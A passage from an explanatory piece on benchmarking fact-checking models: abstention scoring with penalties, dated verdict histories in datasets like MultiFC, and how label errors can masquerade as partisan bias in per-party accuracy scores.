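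Another option is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong one. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right is above c / (1 + c). With c = 19, the threshold is 95%. But if 5% of labels are wrong at random, a model that is 97% sure of an answer has only a 92.3% chance of matching the label, so it would score better on average by abstaining. Heavy penalties therefore make sense only if the labels are more reliable than the confidence threshold.

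### Storing dates and later changes

A dataset needs more than one entry for a verdict that changes. For Li-Meng Yan's claim, it could store the dates of her interview, the original rating and the withdrawal, along with PolitiFact's explanation. Each test could then use the verdict that fits the evidence it allows, or leave the claim out.

MultiFC records part of this history. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* lists separate fields for the date of the claim and the date of publication, but no field for a later change. No published experiment seems to have tested how much a full history would change models' scores. The main difficulty is maintenance, since somebody has to revisit the archive regularly and work out why an entry has changed or disappeared. Research groups would also need to use the same dated version of the dataset for their scores to be comparable.

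### Reporting by rating, party and fact-checker

Separate scores for each party and fact-checker can expose a model that does well overall by rejecting one party's true statements or by learning one newsroom's habits, but they require a large test set. Roitero and colleagues balanced their PolitiFact sample by party and rating, and *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) describes the same design, with ten statements for each combination. For a model that is right 80% of the time, ten statements give a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 246 statements per combination, or nearly 3,000 for six ratings and two parties from a single fact-checker.

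Some combinations of party and rating are too rare to score separately. Ostermeier counted only four Pants on Fire ratings for Democrats in 13 months. Researchers can combine ratings or years to get larger groups, but they lose some of the detail that separate scores are meant to provide.

A gap in a model's accuracy between groups may also come from the labels. Suppose a model is right on 90% of each party's statements, and its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong for one party and 15% for the other, the model scores 86% on the first party and 78% on the second. The fact-checker's errors cause the entire eight-point gap, which could be mistaken for political bias in the model. Rechecking a random sample of each party's labels, without seeing the original verdicts, would help to show whether a gap comes from the labels or the model.
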